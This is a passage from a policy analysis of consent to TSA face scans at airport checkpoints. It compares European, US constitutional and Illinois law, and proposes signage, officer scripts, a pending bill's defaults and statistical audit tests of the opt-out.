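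The Supreme Court limited what counts as consent in *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), when it ruled that going along with a claim of lawful authority is not enough. Police had told a woman they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of the warrant. The traveler in AJL's survey whose officer said the scan had been mandatory "since January 1st" would have a good argument under *Bumper*, even if the traveler had given in without protest.

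These questions mostly don't arise in airport screening. In *United States v. Aukai* (2007), a man arrived at Honolulu airport without identification, walked through the metal detector and was selected for a further search. A handheld detector went off near his pocket. He said he no longer wanted to fly and asked to leave, but officers continued the search and found drug equipment. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the search. It abandoned its earlier view that the legality of airport searches depends partly on passengers' implied consent, and held that the searches are reasonable because they keep weapons and explosives off aircraft. The court reasoned that if passengers could leave at the last moment, terrorists could keep testing security until they got through.

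Under *Aukai*, a passenger cannot change her mind once the search has begun, whereas Article 7 of the GDPR lets her withdraw consent at any time. The court at least did not pretend that the man had agreed to the search.

A face scan does not detect weapons, so a court would have to extend *Aukai* to cover it. An extension seems likely, because TSA uses a traveler's identity to decide how closely to screen her. The government could also argue that photographing a face is not a search. The Supreme Court remarked in *United States v. Dionisio* (1973) that nobody can reasonably expect his face to be "a mystery to the world", though the Court was not considering software that turns a face into a template.

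Supporters of TSA's face scans argue that they are constitutional because they are optional. McKenly Redmon, a legal scholar, replies that the option may not be truly voluntary when travelers are warned of delays and signs use vague terms such as "biometric identity technology" instead of "facial recognition", according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*. If the reasoning in *Aukai* covers the scans, the government would not need consent, so neither argument would decide the case. Redmon's evidence about signs and pressure would matter much more if a court found that the scan was a search not covered by *Aukai*.

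### Illinois asks for a signature

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but Illinois has strict rules for private companies. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, before a company collects someone's fingerprint or a scan of their face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must also obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically.

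People can sue companies that skip these steps. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without a written release. The Illinois Supreme Court held that his mother could sue without showing further harm, because losing the right to control his biometric data was injury enough. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

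The Illinois statute is much less demanding about whether consent is freely given. It accepts a written release that an employee signs as a condition of employment. Serco's workers could therefore have given valid releases in Illinois even though they could have lost their jobs for refusing, provided the company had told them what it was doing and collected their signatures.

A second Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, has applied to hiring since 2020. An employer that uses AI to analyze recorded interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain in general how the software works and what characteristics it considers, and get their consent. It may not use AI to evaluate an applicant who has not consented. But the law does not require the employer to offer a different kind of interview to an applicant who refuses, so she may no longer be considered for the job.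 If she needed the job, she would know what she was agreeing to but have no acceptable alternative. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, some applicants could choose a human interviewer, an option that Illinois does not guarantee.

### One checkpoint, different answers

Suppose a legible sign at the front of a lane says the face scan is optional. Nobody asks the traveler anything. She slides in her license and looks up, and a camera takes her picture.

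| Law | Has she consented? | Could the scan be lawful anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and its UK version | No, because she has not explicitly agreed | Yes, if another legal ground covers it and the scan is necessary and proportionate |
| Fourth Amendment | Perhaps, depending on all the circumstances | Probably, as part of reasonable airport screening |
| Illinois biometric law | No, because she has signed nothing | Not for a private company; the law does not bind TSA |

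In Europe, consent to the use of biometric data must be explicit as well as affirmative. Someone who slides her license into a machine to reach her flight has not explicitly agreed to anything about her face. An airport operator might argue that stepping up to a marked camera is itself an affirmative action, but SEA lost with much the same argument about its signposted gates.

The European rule will sometimes be wrong about an individual. A traveler who read the sign, understood it and decided she did not mind has consented by Simmons's standard, but not under the GDPR. This error is minor, because an officer can correct it by asking her.

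The American answer depends more on details. Evidence that she had read the sign would help the government show consent, but if an officer had told her the scan was required, the government probably could not show it. If the judge followed *Aukai*, these facts might not matter. The scan could then be lawful for every traveler in the line, including those who did not know they could refuse, but the ruling would not establish that any of them had consented.

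The strictest American rules on face scans do not apply to TSA checkpoints. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, TSA can rely on a sign, while a shop would need a written release from each customer whose face it scanned.

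## Design and disclosure standards, and how to test them

American law leaves TSA largely free to decide how it offers the face scan, so the agency could adopt a better procedure without waiting for Congress or a court. The standards proposed here cover each step from check-in until the traveler is past the podium. Each addresses a failure that auditors, experimenters or travelers have described, and most need no new equipment.

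### Before the podium

A traveler should learn about the choice before she joins the line, first from the airline's check-in message and then from a sign and a spoken announcement at the entrance. Many of AJL's respondents never saw a sign. Earlier notice gives people more time to decide, which seems to weaken a default's influence.

The notice should say "facial recognition" or "face scan". "Biometric identity technology" is accurate, but many people do not think of a face photo as a biometric. The airport should translate the notice into the languages its passengers most often speak. Buolamwini and colleagues also suggest intercom announcements, which would reach people who cannot see or read a sign.

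The notice also has to begin by telling travelers that they can refuse, because they may know they are being photographed and still think it is compulsory. In a 2020 privacy assessment that Buolamwini and colleagues quote, TSA recognized a risk that passengers would not know it was photographing them, but considered the risk dealt with, partly because posing for the camera makes the process "completely overt and obvious".

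### At the podium

The camera should stay off until the traveler has chosen. At present, inserting the license switches it on, so travelers may learn of the choice too late to use it. The device should read the license first and then wait for someone to press a button. A shutter over the lens would let the traveler see that the camera was off and that she could still object until it opened.

The officer should then ask a neutral question, such as "Camera or officer check?" Even a traveler who missed every sign would learn from it that she has two options. Anyone who shrugs or doesn't understand should get the officer check, because a traveler who would have accepted the camera loses very little by seeing an officer instead.

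The phone-search experiments suggest that a spoken notice removes only part of the pressure to agree, so larger airports should also offer two equally visible lanes, marked "Camera" and "Officer". People in the camera lane should still press a button before the camera comes on, since some will have joined that lane only because it was shorter.

Automatic gates need a version of the question that works without an officer. TSA is adding more of these gates, as Liang reports in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (2026). A gate could show two buttons of the same size and color, and pressing "Officer" should bring the traveler to an officer who is available to check her license.

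Both routes need enough staff and equipment to take about the same time. To avoid delays like the ten-minute ones in AJL's survey, every podium should have what an officer needs for a manual check, and the officer who hears the refusal should do the check on the spot.

Nobody should have to explain a refusal, and officers should not argue with one or invent consequences. When Senator Jeff Merkley tried to decline at Reagan National Airport in 2023, an officer wrongly told him that it would cause significant delays, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*. Another officer, described in AJL's report, answered a request to opt out by pointing to a security camera in the ceiling and saying, "you can't opt out of that one." Such remarks suggest to travelers that refusing is pointless. Officers also should not record who refused, or pick anyone for extra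 screening because they refused.

The camera should stay off for travelers under 18, whatever anyone chooses. TSA's policy already exempts them, but one of AJL's respondents reported a lapse. TSA receives every passenger's date of birth before the flight, so the device could keep the camera off automatically once it finds the reservation.

### After the photograph

A traveler who agrees to a face comparison has not agreed to anything else. Keeping her photo for accuracy tests and sharing it with another agency should each require separate consent, and silence should count as refusal.

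Asking everyone three questions would be slow, so TSA should ask about tests only in a marked test lane. But volunteers may differ from other travelers, so the tests could miss errors that affect the groups least willing to take part. TSA could reduce this problem by recruiting and paying testers from those groups.

TSA's complaint form should list face scans as a category. For each airport and month, TSA should also publish how many people used the camera, how many chose the officer, how many gave no answer, and how many complained that the camera had photographed them after they refused.

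### A sign and a script

A sign at the entrance to the line could read:

> FACE SCAN: YOUR CHOICE
>
> TSA uses facial recognition at this checkpoint. You can choose:
>
> CAMERA: We photograph your face, compare it with your ID and delete the photo.
>
> OFFICER: An officer compares your face with your ID without taking a photo.
>
> Both take about the same time. Choosing the officer does not mean extra screening, and you do not need a reason.
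>
> The camera stays off until you choose. If you are under 18, only an officer can compare your face with your ID.
>
> A machine reads your ID either way.

The sign has about 80 words, which take about 24 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. That is fine at the start of a line but too long at the podium, where a sign should have only the heading and the two options.

TSA should post each of these sentences only once it is true. It would have to time both routes before promising that they take about the same time. The promise of deletion covers only the photo of the traveler's face, because the audit that Cope and Ladun describe found that a contractor could copy images of identity documents. Until TSA fixes that, it should not tell travelers that all their information is deleted once they leave. A test lane needs a different sign that states how long TSA will keep the photo.

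At the podium, the officer asks everyone, "Camera or officer check?" At 150 words a minute, the question takes less than two seconds, which leaves about a second for the answer. If a traveler hesitates or asks what the question means, the officer has a longer version:

> "Would you like the camera to check your ID, or should I do it? Either is fine and takes about the same time. You don't need to give a reason."

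Saying those 25 words takes ten seconds. If the traveler asks whether the photo is required, the officer says no. If she chooses the manual check, the officer says "That's fine" and does it. People may favor whichever option they hear first, so officers should mention the camera first on some days and the manual check first on others.

### Opt-in or a better opt-out

PCLOB's staff made 13 recommendations, several of which Buolamwini and colleagues reprint. The staff want TSA to keep the scan voluntary, to get regular independent assessments of its signs and staff training, and to track complaints for recurring problems. They also want DHS to restore or replace the directive that gave citizens a right to opt out. These changes would improve the opt-out but leave the scan as the default.

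The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) wants TSA to halt face recognition at domestic checkpoints while the public debates it. If Congress then approved a program, AJL would want it to scan only travelers who opt in and to require officers to offer the manual check explicitly. Buolamwini and colleagues argue that "opt-out does not work", because travelers think the scan is mandatory and have less power than the officers.

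A halt would barely inconvenience most travelers, since officers can still compare faces with licenses by eye, and the government would have to justify the cameras before installing more. But people who like the cameras could no longer use them, and TSA would lose whatever help the software gives in catching impostors. Many of the failures that AJL found also have simpler remedies. TSA could instead stop adding airports until the existing ones pass the tests described below, which would give it a strong reason to fix the option to refuse.

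The *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would set different defaults for two groups of travelers. For ordinary travelers, the manual check would be the default, and TSA would need "affirmative express consent" before each camera scan. Entering a checkpoint or standing in a line would not count as consent, so even a traveler in a marked camera lane would have to say or press something. TSA would also have to announce the choice aloud, treat people the same whichever check they chose, and generally keep face data within the agency.

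TSA could use the camera on members of PreCheck and other trusted-traveler programs unless they opted out. This rule is weaker than the one TSA now applies to Touchless ID, which members have to opt into.

The bill's text has other gaps. It bans notices that encourage travelers to choose one method over the other, but read literally, the ban covers only notices to trusted travelers. TSA could keep trusted travelers' photos for up to 90 days for testing after giving notice, without asking for separate consent. GAO would report every year on the technology's effectiveness and errors, but the bill does not require it to count refusals or find out whether travelers understood the choice.

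The two defaults help explain why people describe the bill so differently. EPIC (2025) stressed that it would write the ability to opt out into law, while Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up* said it would make the human check the default. The ACLU (2025) called it "a significant step forward". But Papers, Please's *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025), on the Identity Project's website, objected that the new text would authorize TSA to verify passengers' identities and to photograph those who don't show an approved document. The 2023 version would have banned face recognition by TSA unless Congress explicitly authorized it.

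The bill has stalled. The Senate Commerce Committee pulled it from a meeting on July 30, 2025, according to AAAE's *Facial Recognition Bill Pulled from Senate Commerce Business Meeting* (2025). AAAE, which represents airport executives, had asked for the delay, arguing that the bill would stifle innovations meant to handle growing passenger numbers. Airline and travel groups also opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. The tracking service LegiScan lists the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* as still pending in the same committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

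An active choice, with the officer check as the default for anyone who does not answer, would come close to the bill's rule for ordinary travelers. It does not presume that people want the camera or make those who want it ask for it. PCLOB's staff declined to recommend an affirmative signal of consent because they had too little evidence, but TSA could collect that evidence in its own lanes.

### The cost in time and attention

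DHS timed the identity check at an average of 22.8 seconds, so a three-second question would lengthen it by about 13 percent. If one traveler in five needed the ten-second version instead, the average increase would be 4.4 seconds, or 19 percent. TSA screens roughly 2.5 million people on an ordinary day, so three seconds for each would take about 2,080 hours of officers' time, or 260 eight-hour shifts across the country.

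The effect on waiting depends on how busy the podium is. An officer who takes 22.8 seconds per traveler can check about 158 people an hour, and one who takes 25.8 seconds can check about 140. The table shows the average wait at a single podium, calculated with a standard queueing formula that assumes people arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others.

| Travelers arriving per hour | Wait without the question | Wait with the question |
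|---|---|---|
| 80 | 23 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 130 | 1.8 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

The industry's concern about passenger volume is therefore reasonable at peak times. An airport could keep its capacity by opening about one extra podium for every eight. Having an employee ask the question earlier in the line, or using marked lanes with buttons, would take less of the officer's time. Officers can also ask while the traveler is getting out her license, which makes the real delay shorter than three seconds. Where the X-ray machine is slower than the identity check, a slightly longer identity check may not delay anyone's arrival at the gate.

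Three seconds is also about how much time TSA's new automatic gates save. TSA can't call that time trivial when it spends money to save it, but it could decide to use the time to ask travelers for consent.

Another objection is that people stop reading notices when they see too many. Solove's example of cookie banners shows that people can click through a request with very little thought. Checkpoints can address this by replacing existing notices instead of adding more. An airport that already has screens around the line could use one of them to show the sign described above. Most people fly rarely enough that one short question per trip is unlikely to tire them.

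Frequent fliers who are asked on every trip whether they accept a face scan may start to answer without thinking. TSA could let them save a preference, but then it would hold a list of people who refuse face scans, and many of them would object to that more than to being asked each time. A safer option is to let travelers choose at check-in, for that trip only, with the choice printed on the boarding pass.

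### When asking is the wrong approach

A person using someone else's license is unlikely to choose the camera if he thinks an officer is easier to fool. If the software catches many impostors whom officers miss, making the scan optional lets those impostors avoid it. TSA would then have to improve the manual check or ask Congress to make the camera compulsory. If the manual check is good enough, the camera is mainly a convenience, and TSA can safely offer a real choice.

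Consent is also the wrong basis for comparing travelers with photographs of suspects. Such a search is meant to find people who would not agree to it, and one traveler's permission does not determine whether the government should search everyone else. Consent is equally unsuitable where refusing is too risky to be a real option, as it was for the Serco Leisure workers who faced possible discipline.

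In these cases, requiring the scan by statute would be more honest than posting a sign that says "optional". The statute should specify what the government may use the photograph for, set a deadline for deleting it and limit sharing. It should also give anyone the software rejects a prompt check by a person, provide for independent audits, and expire after a few years so that Congress has to look at the results before renewing it. A compulsory scan would still need a good justification, and some people would object strongly. But nobody would claim that the travelers had volunteered, and those who objected could complain to the legislators who voted for it.

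### Testing the option

An airport can formally meet every standard and still fail to offer travelers a real choice. Four tests would show how the option to refuse works in practice, and an independent body such as the DHS inspector general should run them.

The simplest test is to send undercover travelers to refuse the optional scan. They should vary in age, race and accent, and the officers should not know they are testers. Some should decline firmly and others should ask, "Do I have to?", because officers may treat a hesitant traveler differently. Each tester records what the officer said, whether the camera came on, and whether any extra screening followed.

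In AJL's survey, the camera scanned 12 percent of the people who asked to opt out. If that were the true rate, 25 refusals by undercover testers would have a 96 percent chance of revealing at least one such failure. Showing that failures are rare takes more tests. If 300 refusals produced no failures, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent.

The testers can also time both routes, starting when they reach the front of the line. Half of them, picked at random, should choose the camera and the other half the officer, in the same lanes and at the same hours. If individual times typically vary by about 15 seconds around the average, 141 testers on each route would be enough to detect a five-second difference. TSA should publish the slowest times as well as the average, because an average can hide rare long delays. If 19 refusals in 20 cause no delay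 and the other one takes an extra ten minutes, the average delay is only 30 seconds.

The third test is a short interview with a random sample of travelers just past the checkpoint. The interviewer should begin with an open question, such as "What would have happened if you hadn't wanted a photo?", because asking "Did you know it was optional?" gives away the answer. Later questions can cover when the traveler learned about the choice, which check she would have preferred, and how free she felt to ask for it. With 400 interviews, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The most important figure is the share of people who used the camera, would have preferred a check by the officer, and did not know they could ask or did not feel able to.

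The last test is an experiment in working lanes. A random schedule would assign each lane to one of three procedures each hour. In the first, a sign explains the opt-out and the officer says nothing about it. In the second, the officer adds, "You can decline the photo." In the third, the officer asks the neutral question and waits for an answer. The signs at the entrance stay the same, so travelers cannot choose a procedure by choosing a lane.

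Suppose 0.2 percent of travelers get the manual check under one procedure and 1 percent under another. The usual formula for the number of travelers needed under each procedure is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.002 and p₂ is 0.01. The first two numbers give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The answer is about 1,460 travelers per procedure.

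That is a minimum. Only about three of the 1,460 travelers in the first group would get the manual check, and a standard correction for such small counts raises the requirement to about 1,700. Travelers who meet the same officer in the same hour also tend to behave alike. A slight similarity (a correlation of 0.01 among about 150 travelers an hour) would raise the requirement to about 4,200 per procedure, or 28 hours in one lane. An airport with ten lanes could run all three procedures in little more than one working day, although TSA should spread the test over several airports and seasons. Detecting smaller differences takes many more travelers: about 11,700 per procedure to distinguish 0.2 from 0.4 percent, by the basic formula.

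The lane counts and the interviews have to be read together.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Few people choose the officer under any procedure, and nearly all knew they could | The sign works, and a well-run opt-out is probably enough |
| Few choose the officer under any procedure, but many in the sign-only lanes did not know they could | Few people are missing a check they wanted, but the sign-only lanes are not obtaining consent |
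| More choose the officer once the staff mention the option, and the neutral question adds little | Ignorance was the main obstacle |
| Mentioning the option changes little, but the neutral question has a large effect | The default or the wording was deciding for many people |
| Few choose the officer, but many say they wanted to and felt unable to ask | Pressure remains, and separate lanes or buttons may help |

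If more people choose the officer check under the neutral question, some of them may not object to face scans and may have had no view until the officer asked. Changing the order of the options would help identify them. If many more people chose the officer check when it came first, their answers would be weak evidence of how they feel about the camera. They would still have made a choice, which the sign-only lane did not require of them.

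A small difference could affect many people. If all 2.5 million daily travelers encountered the camera, a rise from 0.2 to 1 percent in the share checked manually would mean 20,000 more manual checks a day.
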